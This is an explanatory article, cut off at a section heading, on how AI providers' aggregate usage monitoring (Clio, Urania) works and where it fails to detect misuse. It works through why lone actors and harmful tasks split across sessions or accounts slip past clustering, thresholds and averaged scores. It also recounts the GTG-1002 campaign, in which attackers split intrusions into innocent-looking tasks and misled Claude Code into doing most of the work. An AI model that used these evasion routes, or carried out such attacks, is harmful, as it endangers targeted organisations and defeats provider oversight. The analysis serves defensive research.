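# What aggregate usage monitoring misses when it is used to detect AI misuse

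## How aggregate usage monitoring works and what it catches

Aggregate usage monitoring is the analysis of many conversations with an AI model together, with the results reported as patterns rather than individual records. The companies that run AI models, called providers, use it to learn what people do with their products, such as how much of the traffic is programming help or which requests become common after a new feature appears. They also use it to look for misuse, which is use that breaks the provider's usage policy or helps someone do harm. For example, a spam operation spread over many accounts may look harmless in each chat but still stand out when software compares the chats.

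The method also has gaps, most of which follow from its design. A well-documented example of that design is Clio, a system that the AI company Anthropic described in December 2024 and runs on conversations with its model Claude.

### Why providers group conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) gives several reasons why a provider cannot simply read its traffic. People send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could review, and they include private and business information in them. The work is repetitive, and some of the content would distress reviewers. Usage data can also reveal information about a company's customers to competitors, though this is a concern more for publishing the data than for reviewing it.

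Another reason to group traffic is to find risks that nobody anticipated. Before a release, developers test a model with benchmarks and with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Both cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of. Grouping software sorts whatever is in the traffic, and analysts look through the groups for anything they did not expect. Tamkin and colleagues compare the result to Google Trends, which shows what many people search for without showing any one person's searches.

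### From conversation to cluster

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations, usually random. Each analysis in the 2024 paper used between 25,000 and about 2.3 million conversations. Analysts can first narrow the sample by having a model answer a yes-or-no question about every conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics.

The first step is to extract attributes of each conversation, which the paper calls "facets". A program computes some of them directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model answers a question, such as what the user is asking for overall. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. Its instructions were to answer in at most two sentences, leave out names and other proper nouns, and be specific about harmful content. One facet for safety work is the concern score, a model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how worrying a conversation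 looks. A chat about favourite books would get a 1, and an explicit threat of violence a 5.

Next, a second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates, so summaries with similar meanings end up near each other. Because conversations are grouped by these embeddings, a detail that the summary leaves out has no effect on which group the conversation is placed in.

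The third step groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm from the 1950s and one of the simplest of its kind. Someone chooses a number of groups, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until little changes. In effect it looks for a grouping that keeps the following sum small, where $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation *i* and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of the group to which that conversation belongs:

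$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2$$

Each resulting group is a cluster, a set of conversations grouped by similarity in meaning. Two properties of the algorithm matter for detection. It puts every conversation into exactly one cluster, even if the conversation fits poorly, and the choice of *k* determines the average cluster size, which is *n/k* for *n* conversations. In the paper's cost estimate, 100,000 conversations form 1,000 clusters of about 100 each. Anthropic does not publish the values of *k* it uses, saying they could show how much coordinated activity would not form its own cluster.

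In the fourth step, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version) names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that it can describe what distinguishes the cluster. It writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description.

A run can produce thousands of clusters, too many to read as a list, so the last step organises them into a hierarchy. The software embeds the cluster names and descriptions, sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to a parent category and renames the parents to match their contents. The process repeats level by level until a manageable number of top categories remains.

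In one of the paper's examples, from a public collection of chats called WildChat, a user wanted a caption for a short video about why small local businesses should use video marketing. The conversation was summarised as a request for a social media caption. It was then grouped into a cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", which sat two levels below a category on digital marketing for businesses. An analyst can browse these categories on a map or a tree and colour them by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at \$48.81, about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

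### Privacy layers and accuracy

Clio has four layers that keep private information from analysts. The first is an instruction to leave this information out of the conversation summaries. The second is the aggregation threshold, the minimum number of accounts and conversations a cluster needs before anyone may see it. A thousand chats from one account would not meet the account minimum. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. In the third layer, the model that describes the clusters is told to omit private details. In the fourth, another model audits the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private details.

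Anthropic tested the layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, which the company defines broadly enough to include details that point to a small business or village. The figure was about 1.5% after the summary step, and the grader found none in the final cluster descriptions. The grader was a model that had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 prepared examples. These results are empirical evidence, not proof, and Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Urania* that earlier systems which cluster and summarise conversations offer no formal privacy guarantee.

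Tamkin and colleagues tested the system's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic chats that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known topics. They ran the chats through the summary and clustering steps and gave the system the list of topics. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop mostly to Claude's reluctance to handle such material, which also made the test chats worse, and partly to overlap between the categories.

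The 94% figure measures how well the system recovers the main topics of a dataset in which topics averaged nearly a thousand chats each. It does not measure recall, the share of real misuse that a monitor catches.

Reviews of real conversations support the same conclusion. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 conversation summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries covered long conversations on several topics, and they left out some requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers' concern ratings for the same conversations agreed well with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.84). When the team checked 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

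### What providers use now

Anthropic still runs the system, which it has called Anthropic Insights since August 2026. The basic steps are the same, and the biggest change is in who may use the results. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies on about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received cluster descriptions and counts, but never the conversations. Anthropic's own research has also moved beyond chat. One recent analysis covers about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from about 235,000 people.

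Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the technical notes to the pilot, describes several weaknesses in the clusters. Two runs on the same data produce different groupings. Small differences in how the model words its summaries can split one topic over several clusters, while a small topic may share a cluster with unrelated ones. Roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, span more than one topic, but each gets only one cluster and one description. The model's instructions also favour cluster names that highlight harmful behaviour. This helps analysts notice real harm, but it makes some clusters sound worse than the typical conversation in them, and Anthropic advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

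According to the same notes, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users per cluster "substantially". Privacy specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot data. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Higher minimums make such links less likely but also remove more small patterns from research results.

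Google has taken the privacy side further. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people create and edit pictures with AI, applied Google's Urania system to 2.1 million conversations with its Gemini chatbot. Urania uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a published result. In the standard definition, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a parameter. The study kept ε at or below 0.04 for its statistics, which means a change of at most about 4%. It also left out clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. OpenAI uses automated classifiers to produce Signals, its statistics on how people use ChatGPT. Software removes identifying details from the messages before the classifiers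 process them, and no researcher reads the text. Regional figures appear only where privacy thresholds allow, according to OpenAI's report on the data.

All of these publications cover research into ordinary use, but a provider that wants to act against misuse must at some point know which account to close.

### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic runs Clio in two ways. In research runs, it applies all four privacy layers. In safety runs, it drops the aggregation thresholds and the final audit of cluster descriptions, and staff can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls the safety version "a different version of Clio".

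| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To describe how people use Claude | To find misuse and act on it |
| Aggregation thresholds | Apply | Do not apply |
| Final audit of descriptions | Applies | Does not apply |
| Link to accounts | None | Results lead back to accounts |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and in some cases outside researchers and the public | A few authorised staff |
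| Traffic in the 2024 paper | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | The same, plus part of the traffic from Anthropic's API |

Customers' own software calls the model through the API. Some API customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing, apart from stated exceptions. Anthropic excludes these accounts from both kinds of run.

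A harmful activity may be missing from published research data because it fell below the threshold, so its absence is weak evidence that the provider's safety staff could not see it. The safety staff's own runs have no threshold, but they can still miss activity because they depend on samples, short summaries and k-means. Tamkin and colleagues name rare behaviour as a fundamental limitation of the system.

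When a research run turns up violations of the usage policy, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, whose job is to prevent misuse. The team then knows that a pattern exists, but it cannot tell from aggregated data alone who is responsible.

Anthropic says safety runs have been most useful when nobody knew quite what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. In the months before that year's US general election, staff screened for conversations about politics and voting and examined the clusters. Much of what they found was ordinary, such as explanations of how the political system works. For some clusters, they did further runs, read a limited number of individual conversations and removed accounts, mostly for producing campaign material,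 which Anthropic's policy forbids.

People make the decisions. Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automated action based on clusters alone, since a cluster whose name suggests misuse can include users who did nothing wrong.

### What the safety runs caught

Tamkin and colleagues describe three kinds of abuse found through Clio. The first was search-engine spam. A large cluster consisted of requests from many accounts for search keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the usage policy. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to a coordinated operation, and removed them. Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Clio* (2024), dates the discovery to late September and describes the accounts as an automated network.

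The second case, sexually explicit role-play, also involved many accounts, all using the same complex prompt structure. The individual conversations did violate the policy in this case. Anthropic generally does not remove an account for one such violation, but it removed these because they acted together.

In the third case, a large amount of traffic from several accounts looked suspicious, and investigators found that the account owners were reselling access to Claude without permission.

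The cases all involved a large number of similar conversations. That similarity made the activity visible as a cluster, and in the first case it was also the main evidence that anything was wrong. Grouping by meaning helped because several of these operations varied their format enough that a simple search for matching text would have missed them. It probably also helped that spam and resale are profitable only in bulk, so the people behind them could hardly avoid producing the volume that Clio is good at showing.

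These cases are limited evidence about detection in general. Anthropic offers them as examples of what the tool has contributed, and there is no count of comparable operations that it missed. All three also involve commercial or nuisance abuse at scale, which is unlike misuse by a person who needs only a few answers to do serious damage.

### Classifiers and account investigations

Aggregate monitoring is one of several layers of safeguards, and others can catch what it misses. One of these is the per-conversation classifier, an automated check that judges one conversation at a time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of these classifiers, each a Claude model instructed or trained to detect one type of violation. They run during the conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's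 answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. A single bad request is enough to trigger a classifier. But the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so they must use little compute, and they must wrongly flag only a small share of legitimate use. They also tend to recognise only the harms they were built to detect. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. This could be a routine software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a check that examines one click at a time cannot distinguish between them.

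Account investigations look at everything one user does. Sumers and colleagues built a system in which a model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites specific interactions, which a human reviewer can open to check the conclusion. Reviewers found 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. The system flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them. Its main advantage over clustering is that it doesn't need many people to do the same thing, but it does need the relevant activity to be under one account. Anthropic's investigators also use other leads, such as sudden spikes in an account's activity, reports from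 outside the company, and posts on hacker forums.

Whether aggregate monitoring detects a particular case of misuse depends on four conditions. First, the traffic must have been recorded. There is nothing to analyze later if the provider did not keep the conversation, or if it took place on a private machine with an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters, so that anyone can run it). Second, the pattern must be large enough to form a cluster that an analyst would notice. Third, its parts must be grouped together. In a split task, a harmful task divided into requests that each look harmless, the pieces may end up in different clusters, under different accounts or at different companies. Fourth, the text must reveal the harm, which is not guaranteed because a criminal and a security professional may type much the same request.

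## Why a single rare actor does not show up

Aggregate usage monitoring finds patterns that many conversations share. A person who needs only a few answers to do harm may have too few conversations to form one. Several steps of the analysis make this person harder to detect, and an example with invented numbers shows how much each step matters. Suppose one person with one account has 20 harmful conversations with a model in a month, and the provider analyses a random 1% of that month's traffic.

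### The sample

Each of the 20 conversations has a 99% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

In about four months out of five, the analysis would contain none of this person's conversations, and no later step could make up for that. In the other months, the sample would usually contain just one, since the chance of drawing two or more in any given month is below 2%. Anthropic found the spam network by comparing many similar requests, which isn't possible with a single conversation.

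A larger sample removes most of this problem. If the provider analysed 14% of its traffic, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 20 conversations. Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that analysis costs about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, so a run on 100 million conversations would cost about \$49,000.

How a provider draws its sample also affects the odds that a rare actor appears in it. For some analyses, Anthropic picked the model's replies at random and then took the conversations they came from, which favours long conversations. For others it picked conversations directly, so a single question was as likely to be chosen as a fifty-turn exchange. The company published the size of these samples but not its total traffic, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of conversations a run covers.

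### The aggregation threshold

Even if the sample contains one of the harmful conversations, clustering can hide it. If the conversation is unlike everything else in the sample, it may end up in a tiny cluster of its own, which a research run drops because it is below the aggregation threshold. More probably, the conversation joins the nearest large cluster. For instance, a question about making a toxic compound might join hundreds of questions from chemistry students. That cluster passes the threshold, but analysts see only its description and statistics.

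Anthropic has not published the threshold's value. The appendices to the 2024 paper describe the prompts and models in detail but give no minimum cluster size, and Anthropic's 2026 technical notes mention a minimum number of conversations and accounts without giving either figure. The exact value hardly matters for a lone actor, because all 20 conversations come from one account. An account minimum of two would remove a cluster containing only those conversations.

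The same notes describe how a single conversation can still become visible. Anthropic also hides any overlap between categories that has too few users, such as the highly frustrated users within one cluster. But if a cluster has 100 conversations, and the published figures show 70% at low frustration and 29% at medium, a reader can work out that the remaining conversation was at high frustration. Anthropic does not treat this as a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn about an identifiable person. It would not help much with detection either, because if the categories were concern scores, a reader would learn that one conversation had scored 5, but not what it was about or who wrote it.

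### What a safety run changes

Anthropic's safety staff work without the threshold and can trace results to accounts. If a harmful conversation forms its own small cluster, that cluster stays in their results, and staff can trace it to the person responsible. An analyst would still have to notice it among thousands of others.

The harder case is the one in which the conversation has joined a large cluster. Analysts can colour clusters by their average concern score, but the average conceals a single high value. Suppose the cluster contains 2,000 conversations, of which the model scored one at 5 and the other 1,999 at 1. The average is

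$$\frac{5 + 1{,}999 \times 1}{2{,}000} = 1.002$$

A cluster with no harmful conversations at all would have an average of 1.000. Nobody could tell the two apart on a coloured map.

A chart in the 2024 paper gives an idea of how much harmful content a cluster needs before its average stands out. Tamkin and colleagues plotted concern scores for clusters from a sample of 500,000 conversations and left out every cluster with an average below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. A cluster that contains only 1s and 5s reaches that average when nearly 19% of its conversations are 5s, or 375 out of 2,000. Even if the provider analysed all of its traffic and all 20 of the harmful conversations landed in one cluster of that size, the average would be only 1.04, although a score of 5 is supposed to mean that a conversation needs immediate review. The 1.75 cut-off applied to a chart, and there is no evidence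 that safety staff use it to decide what to review.

The cluster's description is unlikely to help either. The model that writes it receives a random 50 of the 2,000 summaries, so the harmful one has a 2.5% chance of being included. Even if it is, the model will probably leave it out of the description, because it is instructed to write a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. The model is also instructed to be specific about harmful behaviour, but its task is to describe the group, which in this case is chemistry students. Authorised staff can open sample conversations from a cluster, but the interface offers representative ones.

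Smaller clusters would improve the odds of detection. In a cluster of 100, a single score of 5 raises the average to 1.04, and the harmful summary has a 50% chance of reaching the model that writes the description. But somebody would have to look through many more clusters. A million conversations form 500 clusters of 2,000, or 10,000 clusters of 100.

Staff can also narrow the data before clustering, as Anthropic did for conversations about the US election. If staff first selected conversations about a particular type of weapon, they would exclude most of the chemistry students, and the harmful conversation would be among far fewer others. This is probably the most useful step staff can take in a safety run to detect a rare actor. But it works only for dangers that someone has already thought of, and the main reason to group traffic was to find dangers that nobody had thought of.

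Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse" because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

### Scoring every conversation separately

The model gives each sampled conversation its own concern score, and the single 5 disappears only when the software averages the scores. If staff sorted the 2,000 conversations by score, the harmful one would be at the top of the list. This would take little more computing than clustering does, because reading the conversations one by one already accounts for \$45.00 of the \$48.81 that Tamkin and colleagues estimate for a run of 100,000 conversations.

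Sorting would find a lone actor only if the sample included at least one of the actor's conversations and the model recognised the harm in it. The second condition is hard to check. Human reviewers broadly agreed with the model on which of 200 conversations were more worrying, but that does not show how often the model gives a dangerous conversation a low score.

Tamkin and colleagues found clear gaps in Anthropic's classifiers, which also judge conversations one at a time, when they compared them with the concern scores. Across clusters, the average concern score and the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for a novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations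 of sexually explicit text. The researchers could see these gaps because many conversations shared them. If a classifier fails on a type of request that only one person makes, no cluster will reveal the failure.

A sorted list is also a different kind of monitoring, because aggregate analysis reports patterns and the list singles out one conversation. The other 1,999 conversations add nothing to the finding, and an analyst has to open the one with the high score to learn what it means. The list is in effect a per-conversation classifier, and like all such classifiers it produces many false alarms when real misuse is rare, even if its error rate is small. It also gives up the privacy promise that Anthropic makes for its research runs, which according to its help page look at broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual".

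A provider could compromise by reporting the highest score in each cluster instead of the average. The chemistry cluster would then show a 5, and staff would know to look more closely. But that 5 would depend entirely on one person's conversation, which the aggregation threshold is meant to prevent in a research run. The score would be useful in a safety run, though it would amount to an alert about one conversation with a topic label attached.

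### Differential privacy

Thresholds and averages make a lone actor hard to see. Differential privacy, which Google's *Urania* uses, turns that difficulty into a guarantee. Let *M* be the analysis, *x* a set of conversations, and *x'* the same set with one conversation removed. For any set of possible results *E*, the analysis must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

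The parameter ε controls how much one conversation can change the results, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The inequality must also hold with *x* and *x'* swapped.

The limit on detection follows in one step. Imagine an analyst who reads the published results and uses some test to decide whether a particular harmful conversation was in the data. Let *E* be all the results that would make the analyst answer yes. If the conversation was absent, the chance of a yes is the test's false positive rate, α. If it was present, the inequality limits the chance of a yes to

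$$e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$$

With ε = 1 and δ close to zero, a test with a false alarm rate (α) of 1% can detect the real conversation at most 2.7% of the time. The analyst would do almost as well by guessing. A better test or a more capable AI model would not help, because the limit applies to every test that uses only the published results.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. The table applies the formula, with δ close to zero, to a test with a 1% false positive rate.

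| ε | Highest possible chance of detecting one conversation |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | No useful limit |

At the smallest value in the table, a single conversation is practically invisible.

The guarantee in *Urania* covers one conversation, but the person in the example has 20. Removing all 20 means applying the inequality 20 times, which multiplies ε by 20. With ε = 0.04, the result is 0.8, and the chance of detection is still only about 2.2%. With ε = 1, the result is 20, and the formula no longer limits the chance of detection. A guarantee for everything one user writes would need a different design, which *Urania* describes as an open problem.

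Clio offers no guarantee of this kind because, as Tamkin and colleagues explain, one is difficult to apply to a system that produces detailed text. A single conversation could therefore affect the published descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, researchers recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile against the real system, while the researchers argue that only a formal guarantee would settle the matter. The result has little value for detecting misuse because the attack depends on knowing in advance which person to look for.

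### How much detail formal privacy costs

Some systems have a formal privacy guarantee. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods for extracting insights under strict differential privacy, including Urania, which it describes as a differentially private version of Clio.

*Urania* shows why a rare conversation disappears from such a system. The software groups the conversations, adds random noise to the size of each group, and skips any group whose noisy size is below a minimum. For the remaining groups, a language model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list, which has about 200 words in one version. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Another model then writes the summary from these keywords alone.

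An unusual harmful request has very little effect on this process. The word that makes it dangerous may not be on the list. If it is, the conversation adds 1 to that word's count, while the noise on each count is typically around 7 at the strictest setting in the developers' tests.

The noise also affects ordinary topics. The developers ran the system on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured what share of the topics in the non-private summaries also appeared in the private ones.

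| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high setting. The losses were also uneven. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11%, but topic coverage fell by 36%. The developers suspect that the clustering step systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, though their tests could not show which ones. They attribute much of the loss to this step and think better clustering methods might reduce the loss.

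A rare actor would almost certainly be invisible in these summaries, but mainly because of the coarse grouping and the noise on small counts, rather than the formal guarantee. The tests used a further ε of 1 for cluster sizes and another 1 for choosing the keyword list, so the total at the high setting was 5. According to the formula, that total gives no useful limit for a test with a 1% false positive rate, and limits only tests with a rate below about 0.7%. The system had already lost most of its topics at a setting where the formal guarantee was still fairly loose.

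A summary can be clear and accurate about its main topic even when the analysis behind it has dropped most of the smaller ones, so a reader might not notice how much is missing. When a language model compared the private summaries with the ordinary ones, it rated the private version higher in 62% to 70% of cases, possibly because a summary built from a few common keywords is more focused.

Differential privacy protects only the published output. It prevents outside researchers and the public from finding a lone actor in the results, but the provider still holds the original conversations and can run classifiers on them or investigate an account. The provider's safety staff would face the same limit only if the published results were all they had.

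### The opposite risk

A provider might expose more rare actors by publishing more small clusters, but this would put ordinary users' privacy at risk, because a description of a small group can reveal details about the people in it. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this risk with 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. About 60% of the conversations contained a planted string, such as an invented email address or phone number. Mehta clustered the conversations, summarized each cluster and searched the summaries for the planted strings.

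The result depended heavily on how the summaries were written. One method quoted example conversations, and its summaries leaked at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. The risk to any one user was much lower, since only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared in a summary. Mehta also describes a method that lists keywords instead of quoting, so planted strings have no direct way into the summary.

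Leaks fell to zero when Mehta published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used a pattern search to remove text that looked like contact details. The two safeguards were not tested separately, so it is unclear how much the minimum size contributed. The search also looked for strings that resembled the planted ones, which made it more likely to succeed than it would be with real private details. A search of this kind would miss a phrase such as "the only dentist in the village".

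The safeguards reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%. The clusters that disappeared together contained about 7% of the planted strings and, since Mehta had distributed the strings at random, probably about 7% of the conversations. A minimum cluster size can therefore remove a large share of the topics but little of the traffic. Statistics about typical use barely change, but rare misuse becomes harder to find because it is most likely to be among the topics that disappear.

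*CanaryBench* did not test Clio, whose instructions forbid names and other identifying details in summaries. *CanaryBench*'s threshold also counted conversations rather than people, so 25 conversations from one user would have passed. Clio prevents this by requiring a minimum number of accounts, which protects privacy but also hides a lone actor, however many conversations they have.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

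A mass shooting in Canada is a well-documented example of a provider finding a lone actor. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, before apparently killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier.

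OpenAI said it found the account through "automated tools and human investigations" that look for use of its models to further violence, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. It did not specify which tools flagged the account or what the conversations contained, so it is impossible to say whether any form of aggregate analysis played a part. The public statements describe a search for violent misuse that led to one account, followed by a decision about that account. Classifiers and account investigations do this kind of work, which does not require anyone else to have behaved similarly.

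In a research run like Anthropic's, her account alone would not have met any minimum that requires more than one user. Her conversations could have contributed to a larger cluster, perhaps one about violence in general, but the results would not have identified her. OpenAI found her using other methods.

Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected the activity and considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in 2025, but decided that it did not meet the threshold for a referral. Seek Your Sounds gives that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also said that it avoids excessive referrals because an unexpected police visit can be distressing.

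The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government said that OpenAI had met its officials the day after the shooting, at a pre-planned meeting, and had not mentioned the account. OpenAI asked for the RCMP's contact details a day later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for failing to alert the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to DW.

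OpenAI has since changed its rules on referrals. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) records the company's claim that the new rules would have sent the case to the police. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim without the messages. Even if it is correct, nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

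The case is weak evidence about how often providers find people like this. It became public because of the attack, and the available reports do not include how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged or missed. They show that a provider can detect a lone actor without seeing a pattern across many users, and that detection is useful only if the right action follows.

The ban also failed to keep her off the service, even though OpenAI had systems to stop banned users from opening new accounts. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered her second account only after the RCMP had published her name. Investigating one account can reveal a great deal about what its owner does there, but the investigation cannot include a second account until someone connects the two.

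## Harmful tasks split across sessions, accounts and providers

Connecting accounts matters even more when none of them contains anything alarming. In a split task, every request looks harmless, and the harm appears only when someone combines the answers. A monitor can detect the harm only if it analyses the requests together, but aggregate usage monitoring tends to separate them.

### Why clustering separates the parts

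Clustering groups conversations by topic, so it separates the parts of a split task, which have only their purpose in common. For example, someone planning a surprise party might ask a model for a cake recipe in one conversation, an email to a village hall in another and a list of 1980s songs in a third. Clio would group these with other people's recipes, emails and playlists, and no cluster would be about the party.

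Clustering separates the parts of a harmful plan in the same way. Each part joins a cluster of ordinary requests of its kind and is typical of that cluster. This makes a split task harder to find than the lone actor with 20 harmful conversations, because each of those conversations could at least receive a high concern score. The parts of a split task may all score 1, so sorting conversations by score would not bring them to the top. Smaller clusters improve the odds of spotting a single bad conversation, but they make a split task harder to find because two of its parts are less likely to end up in the same cluster.

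The spam network that Anthropic found with Clio was easier to detect than a split task because its accounts made similar requests, so their cluster grew as the spammers did more work. When a harmful task is split into dissimilar requests, each new request may fall into a different, unrelated cluster.

Clio's privacy rules probably make the parts of a split task even harder to connect. The parts of an attack on one company might all mention that company or its servers, but the summaries are supposed to leave out names, so this obvious link would be lost before clustering.

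Sampling is another problem. Suppose a split task takes ten conversations and the provider analyses a random 1% of its traffic. To connect anything, the analysis needs at least two of the ten, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} - 10 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{9} \approx 0.004$$

That is about one chance in 230. Even a 14% sample would include two or more of the ten parts only 42% of the time, and two may not be enough to reveal the plan. A provider that wants to find split tasks therefore has to examine nearly all of its traffic and keep earlier conversations long enough to compare them with later ones.

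### One account, many sessions

If all the parts are under one account, the provider can group conversations by account regardless of topic, as in the account investigations Sumers and colleagues describe. For example, a reader who saw a recipe, an email and a playlist side by side could probably guess that there was going to be a party.

Cybersecurity tests suggest that monitors catch many more attacks when they can see all the steps together. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a standard monitor, a language model that judges one conversation at a time. At modest false positive rates, it caught essentially every attack carried out within one conversation, but only about 20% of attacks split across separate conversations under different accounts. The task type and the monitor were the same in both cases, so the difference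 probably comes mostly from how much of the attack the monitor could see at once.

Several people can also share one account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an account used by a resale service with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. If a model summarised this account as one person's work, the summary could hide a harmful project among other customers' requests or show a suspicious pattern that no single customer was responsible for.

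### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

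The group built software around Claude Code that ran many instances of the model at once. The software divided each attack into small technical tasks, tracked progress and collected the results from the sessions. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances received the tasks without the plan behind them. The group also misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

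Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It does not name the tool that detected the attack, but the traffic it describes would have been hard to overlook. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than any person could type. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they identified them and notifying affected organisations. They used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

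It is less clear how the investigators linked separate sessions and accounts. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic found the misuse by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions", but Anthropic's report does not describe this step or give the number of accounts. Most likely, the volume of activity drew attention to part of the campaign, and people pieced the rest together afterwards. Some of the intrusions had already succeeded by then.

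The case shows that a provider can reconstruct a split task once it has a starting point. It is weaker evidence that a provider can find a split task without such an obvious signal, because few harmful plans require attacking 30 organisations at machine speed. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. After the campaign, it improved its cyberattack classifiers and began work on early detection of autonomous attacks and on new ways to investigate large operations spread over many sessions.

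### Linking thousands of accounts

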